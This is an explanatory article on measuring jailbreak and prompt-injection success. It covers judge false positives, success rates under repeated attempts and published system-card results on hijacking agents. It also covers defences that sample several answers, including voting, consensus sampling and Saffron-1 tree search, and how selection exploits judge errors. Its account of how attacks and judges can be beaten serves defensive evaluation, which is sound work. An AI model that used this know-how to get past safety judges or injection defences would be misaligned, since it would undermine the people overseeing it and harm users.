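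Zhang and colleagues had two judges label the same 310,000 responses. In the worst case, a safety classifier used as a judge labelled 18% of individual responses harmful, while a language model following written criteria labelled 1.9%. Over 100 attempts, the gap widened, with the classifier counting 99 of 100 goals as achieved and the language model counting 41. The defence in that test paraphrased requests, and the responses often restated them. The classifier apparently reacted to harmful intent in the restated request, whether or not the response did anything to fulfil it.

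Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem without any jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, and drew 100 answers to each without changing the wording. The success rate was 100% under a refusal-phrase check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It was 80% under a classifier and 50% under a stronger judge, the language model Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide. Some of the answers that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request. One author read answers informally and estimated the true rate at about 42%.

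The retries did find real failures, since a single answer per request had scored zero under all three methods. But at least half of the rise under the phrase check was probably false. An attack that translated requests into less common languages had a 96% success rate under the same check, but only 2.7% when Qwen3 judged the answers. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

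Judges also miss harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a dedicated safety classifier with three general language models on the same responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The language models caught between 6% and 65%. Misses matter less as N grows, at least for easy goals, because the attack will probably produce another harmful response that the judge does catch. More attempts don't correct a false positive, because the attack stops there and the goal is counted as a success.

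For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label more than 6,000 responses that an automated judge had called harmful. On a balanced sample of these, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The sample leaves out obvious refusals, so the judges would do better on ordinary traffic. But a best-of-N attack collects this kind of doubtful response. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks tested to the lowest.

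One correction for judge errors multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This is reasonable for a goal with one flagged response but underestimates success for a goal with many. With a precision of 30%, five flagged responses would include at least one real success 83% of the time if the errors were independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges is less reliable, since on some goals the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

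### Requiring repeated evaluations to agree

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if k separate evaluations all label it harmful. In tests of four attacks on small and mid-sized open models, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the rule had been removing only random judge error. It doesn't catch responses that the judge wrongly labels harmful every time.

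The rule can also discard real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time will flag it in all ten evaluations only 35% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the lower figures as more accurate, but their tests compare judge settings with each other, not with human labels, so they can't show how much of the drop came from discarding real successes rather than false ones.

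Taking a majority vote avoids the second problem but can make the first one worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of candidate answers are right, and a checker always accepts 90% of those and always rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass a check 75% of the time, and the others pass 5% of the time. With one check per answer, 56% of the accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over many checks, the figure falls to 50%, because the wrong answers that usually pass a single check now pass every time. The paper is about problem solving in general, but a judge of jailbreaks could fail in the same way.

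Monteuuis and colleagues also apply their rule to the attack by requiring the same jailbreak to work k times in a row. This measures how consistently a jailbreak works, while ASR@N measures whether it works at least once in N attempts. If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but the chance of ten successes in a row is one in ten billion. Consistency matters to someone who wants to sell a jailbreak or use it on many questions, but an attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need it.

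### How much harm a success represents

Even a response correctly judged harmful can be anything from a vague outline to a usable plan. Zhang and colleagues graded the successful responses from one of their tests on three levels. The lowest level was for responses that had structure but no real content, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task. The middle level was for partly concrete answers that lacked the details someone would need, and the top level was for answers specific enough to act on.

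The test tried the disguised request against a self-check defence on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack reached 67 of 100 goals within 100 attempts, but it got a top-level response for only 24 of them. Of the 469 successful responses, more than half were at the lowest level and 12% were at the top. For two other models, counting only top-level responses reduced the number of goals reached from 22 to 8 and from 15 to 1.

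The stricter threshold cut the number of successful responses by a factor of about eight, but the number of goals achieved by a factor of less than three. Retries explain the difference, since an attacker who gets mostly empty answers can keep trying until one is detailed. A language model graded the answers, so the exact counts depend on its standards. It judged how specific the answers were, not whether they would work.

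The right threshold for success depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a dangerous technical task may need to be correct and usable to cause harm, whereas a harassing message causes harm as soon as someone sends it. A test set that mixes the two and reports a single success rate will overcount successes on some goals or undercount them on others.

### How an attacker recognises a success

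Researchers can compare responses with human labels or known answers. An attacker often has neither, and whether that matters depends on the goal.

For some goals, the attacker can see directly whether an attempt succeeded, as with a payment that a prompt injection triggers or an abusive message that the attacker can read. The attacker can then easily discard every failure, so the formula for repeated attempts applies in full.

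Technical advice is different, because a novice can see that the model has stopped refusing but can't tell whether the answer is right. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often it is. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, for which they knew the answers, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

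(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The tax varied widely between attacks that were about equally good at stopping refusals. Some caused almost no loss, while attacks that heavily rewrote the request reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The exact losses may differ for newer models or for dangerous questions, because the tests used models from 2024 and stand-in questions. Nikolić and colleagues also mention AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, in which the only jailbreak tried caused little loss of ability.

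More attempts don't help a novice attacker tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Suppose that 1% of responses to a request are correct and usable, and another 3% look just as good to the attacker but are wrong. In 100 attempts, the attacker has a 98% chance of finding at least one plausible answer, but the first one found has only a 25% chance of being right, and making 1,000 attempts doesn't change that. If success were obvious when it happened, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of a known success, and 1,000 would make it almost certain.

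Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of ceiling in programming. They let models write code until it passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a more thorough set. Weaker models more often produced code that passed the first set but failed the second, and no number of retries could remove that error. When the researchers added a penalty for wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if they ignored the compute each attempt used. If the harm from a wrong solution outweighs the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts can be zero.

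A plausible answer is less likely to be correct when the goal is hard. In the example, if only 0.01% of responses were correct but 3% still looked correct, the first plausible answer would be right about once in 300 times. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematics, where the share of passing answers that were wrong rose with the number of samples needed to get one past a checker. An unskilled attacker therefore has most reason to doubt a success on the last few goals to succeed on an ASR@N curve.

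A novice could compare many answers and trust the most common one, but that fails if the model tends to make the same mistake. Another model could check the answers, but only if it has the relevant expertise and doesn't refuse, and an attacker with access to such a model might not need the jailbreak. Testing the answers in practice takes time and materials, and may injure the attacker or draw attention. Someone who can test five answers gains little from collecting 500 plausible ones. An expert who can spot most of the wrong answers by reading them gets closer to the 63% chance in the example.

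## Measured success by number of attempts in released models

Much of the public evidence on repeated attempts against recent commercial models comes from system cards, in which developers report their tests of new models. Anthropic's cards give success rates for prompt injection after one attempt and after many.

Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. Extra safeguards reduced those figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In coding environments, the attacker never succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards.

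Both tests used Shade, the security firm Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks as it goes. Anthropic had obtained a stronger version of Shade for the graphical interface, so the contrast between 0% and 78.6% partly reflects the attacker and not only the setting. The news site VentureBeat instead described the two results as the same attack moved from one setting to another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has much lower figures. On Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks, the success rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The card also covers coding, graphical interfaces and web browsing. The table gives results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column shows the rate that the independence formula predicts from the one-attempt rate, assuming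 all scenarios are equally hard.

| Model and test | Attacker | Extra safeguards | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Adaptive | No | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | about 100% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Adaptive | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% at 200 | about 100% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | Adaptive | With or without | 0% | 0% at 200 | 0% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | Fixed attacks | No | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |
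| Opus 5, coding | Adapted to earlier models | No | 0.56% | 32.5% at 200 | 67% |
| Opus 5, coding | Adapted to earlier models | Yes | 0.18% | 10% at 200 | 30% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | Adaptive | No | 0.54% | 7.1% at 200 | 66% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | Adaptive | Yes | 0.25% | 7.1% at 200 | 39% |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional testers | No | 3.70% | 8.5% at 10 | 31% |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional testers | Yes | 0% | 0% at 10 | 0% |

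For the coding, graphical-interface and browser tests of Opus 5, the one-attempt figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The Opus 4.6 figure of 17.8% is probably the same kind of average. The later card lists 14 scenarios for the graphical-interface test, and the 200-attempt percentages all match a whole number of scenarios out of 14, whereas 17.8% would be about two and a half. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, this average may be higher than the success rate of its first attempt.

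The safeguards also differ between rows. In the coding and graphical-interface tests of Opus 5, they are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. No attack did so in any of the 129 browser scenarios, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% of scenarios.

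### Why the measured rates fall below the formula

Except in the rows with no successes, every measured rate in the table is lower than the formula predicts. The results for Opus 5 and the graphical interface show the reason most clearly. Without safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all against the same scenario. The attacker's success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The formula uses the average, 0.54%, as if it applied to every scenario, although the risk varied greatly between them.

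The IPI figures could have arisen in the same way. Suppose only one of the benchmark's 28 scenarios was vulnerable, and 5.6% of attacks on it worked. The average success rate across all 28 would then be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15, almost exactly what Anthropic measured. Other patterns would also fit, and the card doesn't break this result down by scenario, so we can't tell which is right. Rounding also matters with numbers this small. A true one-attempt rate of 0.15% would appear as 0.2%, and the formula would then predict 2.2% for 15 attempts, very close to the measured rate.

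Rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, the chance that 200 independent attempts at a scenario all fail is less than one in a quadrillion, yet all 200 failed in three of the 14 scenarios. Those three must have been much harder than the rest, or the attempts at them must have been far from independent. An attacker that builds each attempt on the last can make dozens of attempts using an idea that does not work. Likewise, two attacks in a fixed collection may rely on the same trick, so a model that resists one resists both.

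Anthropic's totals don't show whether three scenarios survived because they were hard to attack or because the attacker's attempts were correlated. Repeating the whole run would help distinguish the two. If the same three survived again, they are probably hard to attack, though not necessarily immune, whereas if a different three survived, the attacker probably got stuck making similar attempts.

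The gap should widen with more attempts, because attacks succeed in the easy scenarios first. In older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% at ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% at 100.

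A lower success rate per attempt may give little protection against a persistent attacker, as with the self-check defence that Zhang and colleagues tested. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the one-attempt success rate on the graphical interface fell from 28.0% to 17.8%, a real improvement for a user who meets a single malicious web page. But the rate at 200 attempts was 78.6% for both models. For Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, turning on the probes in the graphical-interface test cut the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker broke eight scenarios instead of seven, though the extra one is probably noise.

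### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Anthropic has used two Gray Swan benchmarks, both made up of attacks that people had already found. The older one, Agent Red Teaming (ART), draws on a public arena where thousands of expert testers attack leading models. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic retired ART in 2026 because its models did so well that their scores were too similar to distinguish them. The replacement, IPI, has 1,130 attacks from a later competition, also selected because they transferred well between models. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers helped build it.

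Fixed attacks let testers compare models with fairly little effort, since every model gets the same text. But an attacker limited to a ready-made list can't learn from a failure. Testers also found the attacks by probing older models, so a new model may resist the whole list and still have a weakness nobody has looked for yet. The success rate on a fixed benchmark is best read as a rough estimate of how often an attacker could succeed by reusing known attacks, and a skilled attacker may do much better.

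Anthropic makes the same point in both cards, warning that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and human testers, and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them. The original tests had used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence first.

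The Opus 4.6 card shows even more directly how much measured robustness depends on the attacker's strength. On the graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, the older version of Shade never succeeded within 200 attempts, while the stronger version succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. With extended thinking off, the stronger version raised the rate from 7.14% to 85.7%. The model was the same in each comparison, so almost all of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the older attacker. That attacker was also adaptive, so letting an attacker refine its attempts isn't enough to make a test demanding.

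Claude Mythos 5 is another case where a good benchmark score would have misled a reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. It also did well on IPI, with an attack success rate of 2.6% at 15 attempts. Yet in the browser test, professional testers' attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios (55%) within ten attempts when the model had no extra safeguards. With the safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The 2.6% and 55% rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the attackers both differ.

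Even the results labelled adaptive differ in how closely the attacker had studied the target. For the coding test of Opus 5, Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models, and Anthropic then ran the resulting attacker against Opus 5. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have broken more than 13 scenarios. Anthropic describes the attacker in the graphical interface test as optimised directly against the test cases.

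Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests exaggerate the danger in other ways. The attacker practises on the exact test scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and every further attempt risks detection. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, the agent could also always encounter the planted instructions, which isn't true of a random web page. These are good reasons not to read 78.6% as the chance that a user's agent gets hijacked, but weaker reasons to dismiss the figure, since an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise in private before targeting a victim.

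### Changes from one release to the next

Models have become harder to hijack over the past year, at least where Anthropic ran the same test on several of them. In the February card, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario and no safeguards to face succeeded in 54% of browser scenarios against Sonnet 4.5, 19% against Opus 4.5 and 2% against Opus 4.6. The July card shows the same pattern on harder tests. With extended thinking and again no extra safeguards, attackers broke 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5. The number broken fell from seven to one of 14 on the graphical interface, and from 81 to 11 of 129 in the browser.

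Newer models aren't always more robust, though. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but resisted attacks better in coding and in the browser, though worse on IPI and the graphical interface. Extended thinking also had mixed effects on Opus 4.6. It raised the attack success rate on ART at 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%, but made the model slightly more robust on the graphical interface. Anthropic couldn't find out why the ART rate rose, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret from developers.

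Comparing figures across cards is much riskier. The attack success rate in coding was 0% for Opus 4.6 in February and 32.5% for Opus 5 in July. But Shade is built to keep improving, and the July card doesn't retest Opus 4.6, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the attacker. Grading can change too. The Decoder reported a 63% success rate at 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, while the Opus 4.6 card gives 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts on ART. Between the two reports, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected errors in the benchmark's grading. Anthropic also stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker, which may account for part of the drop if the earlier figure included them.

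The improvement has continued since July, with one exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the model got worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves, so attacks that rely on someone copying an email into a chat may be easier than before. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress for the cheaper Haiku 5.5 as well.

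### Comparing developers

The IPI benchmark also covers models from other companies. These are the success rates within 15 attempts, as Anthropic reports them.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
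| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. Applying the formula to 3.1% gives 38% at 15 attempts, so the successes against Sol were also uneven or correlated.

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. This can only have helped the competitors, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. The choice of attacks is a more serious problem. They came from a competition in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target, so Anthropic doesn't treat Gemini's score as directly comparable. A model will look weak against attacks that people developed by breaking it. Attacks that worked on several earlier models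 will also succeed most often against models with the same weaknesses, and least often against a model whose developer has trained it to resist similar attacks.

The lead is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in resistance to known attacks. It is less certain that the lead would hold against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic's cards give Shade and browser results only for Claude models, so the cards' comparison between developers uses only fixed attacks.

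## What a defender gains by drawing several answers

A service can also draw several answers to a single request. In safest-of-n selection, it generates n candidate answers without showing them to the user, has a judge rate each one, and releases one that the judge rates safe. If the judge rejects them all, the service returns either a standard refusal or the least bad candidate, and whether it may refuse matters as much as how many candidates it draws.

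With a perfect judge, a service that must always release an answer fails only when all n candidates are unsafe. If the candidates are independent and each is unsafe with probability u, the failure rate is u^n. When u is 50%, ten candidates bring the failure rate down to 0.1%. An attack that pushes u to 90% still succeeds against ten candidates 35% of the time, and one that pushes it to 99% succeeds 90% of the time. Getting the failure rate down to 1% takes 44 candidates when u is 90% and 459 when it is 99%.

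A service that can refuse and has a perfect judge would never release an unsafe answer, even if it drew only one candidate. Drawing more would only make it refuse less often. Real judges make mistakes, so extra candidates can make the service less safe.

### Releasing any answer that passes

Suppose that u is 90%, that the judge misses 2% of unsafe answers and rejects 5% of safe ones, and that the service refuses if nothing passes. Each candidate has a 1.8% chance of being unsafe and passing (0.9 × 0.02) and a 9.5% chance of being safe and passing (0.1 × 0.95). The judge rejects the other 88.7%. If the service releases the first candidate that passes,

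P(unsafe answer released) = (0.018 / 0.113) × (1 − 0.887^n).

The first factor is the unsafe share of the answers that pass, about 16%. The second is the chance that anything passes at all.

| Candidates (n) | Unsafe answer released | Safe answer released | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.5% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 25.4% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 58.7% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 84.1% | under 0.001% |

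With one candidate, the service refuses 89% of the time, and those refusals stop the attack. Each further candidate gives the judge another chance to miss an unsafe one, just as false positives accumulate when a tester judges hundreds of responses. The rate of unsafe releases levels off at 16% only because some safe candidates also pass, and the service may release one of those instead. A stronger attack leaves fewer safe candidates. When u is 99%, the service releases an unsafe answer 2% of the time with one candidate, 17% with ten and 64% with a hundred.

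Drawing more candidates gains the service little on a harmful request, because a safe answer is usually a refusal in the model's own words, which is only more personal than the standard one. Extra candidates help mainly on harmless requests. If every candidate answer to a harmless request is safe, a service with one candidate wrongly refuses 5% of the time. With two candidates that falls to 0.25%, and with three to about 0.01%. Under this rule, a larger n leads to fewer refusals but makes the service somewhat less safe.

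Drawing more candidates has the opposite effect if the service can't refuse and instead releases a random candidate when none passes. Unsafe releases then fall from 90% with one candidate to 41% with ten and 16% with a hundred, approaching the same limit they rise toward when the service can refuse. A test without a refusal option will therefore show that extra samples improve safety, even where checking a single answer and refusing if it fails would have been safer.

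### Requiring several answers to pass

A service can use the same candidates much more cautiously by applying a veto rule, releasing one only if all n pass. With n = 3 and the same judge, an unsafe release requires the chosen candidate to be unsafe and pass, and the other two to pass, which has a probability of 0.018 × 0.113², or about 0.02%. But the judge wrongly rejects 5% of safe answers, so requiring three passes makes the service refuse 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of harmless requests.

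A majority rule, which answers if at least two of three candidates pass and releases one of those, falls between the two.

| Rule | Unsafe answer released under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1.8% | 5% |
| Any of three passes | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of three pass | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| All three pass | 0.02% | 14% |

The majority rule lets fewer attacks through than a single candidate does, and it also rejects fewer harmless requests. Only 11% of candidates pass under attack, so two passes out of three are rare. Two wrong rejections out of three are also rare when the request is harmless. The extra candidates give the service more evidence for deciding whether to answer, but the service ignores most of it if it answers after any single pass.

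Because attacks are rare, a stricter rule can wrongly refuse many harmless requests for each unsafe answer it prevents. Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks of this strength. If any pass is enough, it releases about 48 unsafe answers and wrongly refuses about 125 harmless requests. The majority rule cuts the unsafe answers to about six but raises the wrongful refusals to about 7,200, or some 170 for each unsafe answer it prevents. The veto stops nearly all of the remaining six but adds roughly 25,000 wrongful refusals for each one. That many refusals might be justified to prevent help with a pathogen but plainly not to prevent an insulting poem, so a service would probably want different rules for different subjects.

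All of these rules also cost more to run, since the service pays to generate every candidate and to have the judge evaluate it. The service also has to finish the candidates before it can compare them, so the user can't watch the answer appear word by word.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. At the opposite extreme, the judge would miss every unsafe answer to 2% of harmful requests and none to the rest, and it would reject every answer to 5% of harmless requests. Its average error rates would be the same as before, but n would hardly matter. Every rule in the table would release an unsafe answer about 1.8% of the time and refuse 5% of harmless requests. The rule that accepts any pass does better here than under independence, because extra candidates no longer add new mistakes. The veto does much worse, with an unsafe rate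 nearly 80 times the one calculated under independence.

Real judges fall between these extremes. The near-unanimous mistakes that Schwinn and colleagues found among judges are a bad sign for the veto. An attacker also has a reason to look for requests that fool the judge every time, because the veto stops most of the others. Measuring the judge's errors on randomly chosen answers won't show whether they fall on the same requests. To check that, a defender needs to draw several answers to each request.

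Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2025) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that selecting among several answers offers little protection when an attack makes the candidates both unsafe and similar.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a voting defence on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The defence draws three to five answers to the same request, checks each one and follows the majority, refusing if there is a tie. Other defences vote over altered copies of the request. Against 74 jailbreak prompts per model, voting did better than filtering the prompts for suspicious phrases, but worse than having the model DeepSeek-R1 check a single answer. On the smallest DeepSeek model, the single check stopped every attack, while voting let through around 13% to 15%. This is better evidence about judges than about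 voting, because Jaiswal and colleagues describe the voting defence as one that needs no separate judge model. Still, a service that can afford five answers could spend the same money on one answer and a better judge, which looks like the safer choice on this evidence.

Another way to reduce shared mistakes is to draw from different models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that uses no judge at all. It draws an answer from one of k models at random and computes how likely each model was to write that exact text. It then accepts the answer with probability

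(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

where s is the number of models that the operator assumes to be safe. Suppose that two of three models are safe, and that the third has a hidden flaw that makes it write a particular harmful text 30% of the time. If the other two would write that text once in a million times, the method accepts it about once in 100,000 draws. After R rejected draws, it refuses.

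Kalai and colleagues prove that, with R draws, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance of a refusal is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures how far the models' likely answers overlap. So more draws again mean fewer refusals but a weaker safety guarantee. If Z is 10%, going from ten draws to fifty cuts the refusal rate from 35% to 0.5% but makes the bound on risk five times as high.

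The method helps least against jailbreaks, because it protects against a flaw in a minority of the models, and many jailbreaks work on models from several developers. In those cases even the safest models have a high risk, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little, which would make the method refuse almost everything.

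### Saffron-1 and the search for a safe answer

Completing every candidate answer wastes computation, since an answer that starts badly will often end badly. Tree search instead builds answers piece by piece, scores the partial answers with a reward model (a model trained to rate text), and extends only the promising ones. Programmers use such methods to improve mathematical reasoning. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods also help with safety.

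The experiment used a jailbreak that fixes the opening words of Llama 3 8B's answer. A small version of the classifier Llama Guard 3 supplied the scores. Each method got as much computing power as it takes to draw 32 complete answers and release the one with the best score. For each of two test sets, the table gives the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
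|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best of 32 complete answers | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Simple selection beat both standard kinds of tree search, whereas researchers usually see the reverse in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the compute that scoring requires. Selection calls the reward model once per answer, while tree search calls it for every continuation it considers. Letting beam search consider four continuations instead of two cut attack success from 78% to 56% but took 2.6 times as much compute. Tree search also loses one of its usual advantages, because a safe answer has no single correct form for the candidates to agree on.

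Saffron-1 reduces the computation needed for scoring. An ordinary reward model scores one partial answer per call, so comparing 50 possible next tokens takes 50 calls. Qiu and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard that scores every possible next token in one call. At each step, the search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, considers the likely next tokens for each, and retains the highest-scoring combinations. It excludes tokens absent from the training data because their scores are arbitrary. It also stores the computation for openings that several candidates share. Reaching an attack success rate of about 40% took roughly 60 trillion operations with Saffron-1, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative.

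Attack success on Harmful HEx-PHI fell steadily as the search widened, from 83% when it kept one partial answer to 56% with eight and 34% with 64. This is a large improvement, but 34% is still a poor result for a defence, especially because an attacker can try again.

Simple selection also did much worse than the formula for a perfect judge would suggest. If each answer had an 89.7% chance of being unsafe, whatever the request, all 32 candidates would be unsafe about 3% of the time, far below the measured 58%. So either the attack made nearly every answer unsafe on many of the requests, or unsafe candidates often scored higher than safe ones. The published totals don't separate these two explanations. In the first case, some requests would be hard for the defender because almost no draw is safe, just as some goals are hard for an attacker.

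Qiu and colleagues don't report results for the obvious alternative, which is to generate one answer and block it if the Llama Guard classifier flags it as unsafe. A service would want to see that comparison most, because none of the tested methods could refuse based on the score, so each had to release its best candidate, however bad it was. They also don't report how any method treated harmless requests. They limited answers to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, which is too short to show whether an answer that starts safely stays safe.

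However, searching can produce a more useful result than blocking. Qiu and colleagues compared Saffron-1 with a model that other researchers had trained to resist this attack. The trained model opened 77% of its answers with the same refusal sentence. Saffron-1 produced more varied text and, in some of the published examples about self-harm, pointed the user to professional help. Because these examples were selected, they show that Saffron-1 can do this but not how often it does.

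Some other methods offer stronger guarantees. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) track a safety budget as the model writes and prove that, under their assumptions, the answer is safe with a probability approaching one. Such a guarantee covers only what the safety measure captures, so if the measure is a learned score, an answer can satisfy the constraint and still be harmful.

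### How selecting harder finds the judge's mistakes

Saffron-1 and competing methods all search for the highest-scoring answer, which is riskier than accepting the first answer that passes. A score is an estimate, and the highest-scoring of many answers is more likely than the others to be one that the judge has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Researchers call it over-optimisation when selection on an imperfect score is strong enough to lower the true quality of the answers.

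There is a limit to how far selection can change what a model produces. An answer can come out only if it is among the n draws, so selection can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. For the average change, the standard bound is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely selection has made the released answers. The bound comes from ranking all the model's possible answers by score, where x is an answer's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws has the density n·x^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is smaller if some answers have equal scores.

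The bound is 0.19 for two candidates, 1.4 for ten, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Although it grows slowly, a modest average change can include a large increase in harmful answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful and that the judge gives them the highest scores. Selecting from 100 candidates then releases a harmful answer whenever the draws include one, which is 63% of the time.

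A judge can cause this problem even if it is right about nearly everything. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a score that matched true quality except among the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. A single draw falls in that top 5% one time in 20, but with 50 draws, the highest-scoring answer comes from it about 92% of the time. From about 50 draws onward, favouring high scores without always taking the highest gave answers that were 10% better.

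Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, and their algorithm finds it from a sample of answers that have both the judge's scores and true ratings. In some cases it is best not to select at all, because the score is misleading from the start.

The best n depends mainly on the quality of the judge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the selected answer falls short of a good one. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

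C · log(1/ε) / n + ε · √n,

where ε is the judge's typical error and C is larger when good answers are rarer. The first term shrinks with more candidates because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because unusual answers that the judge overrates are also more likely to be among them. The two balance when n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), so a judge with a tenth of the error justifies only about five times as many candidates. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall really does grow with √n.

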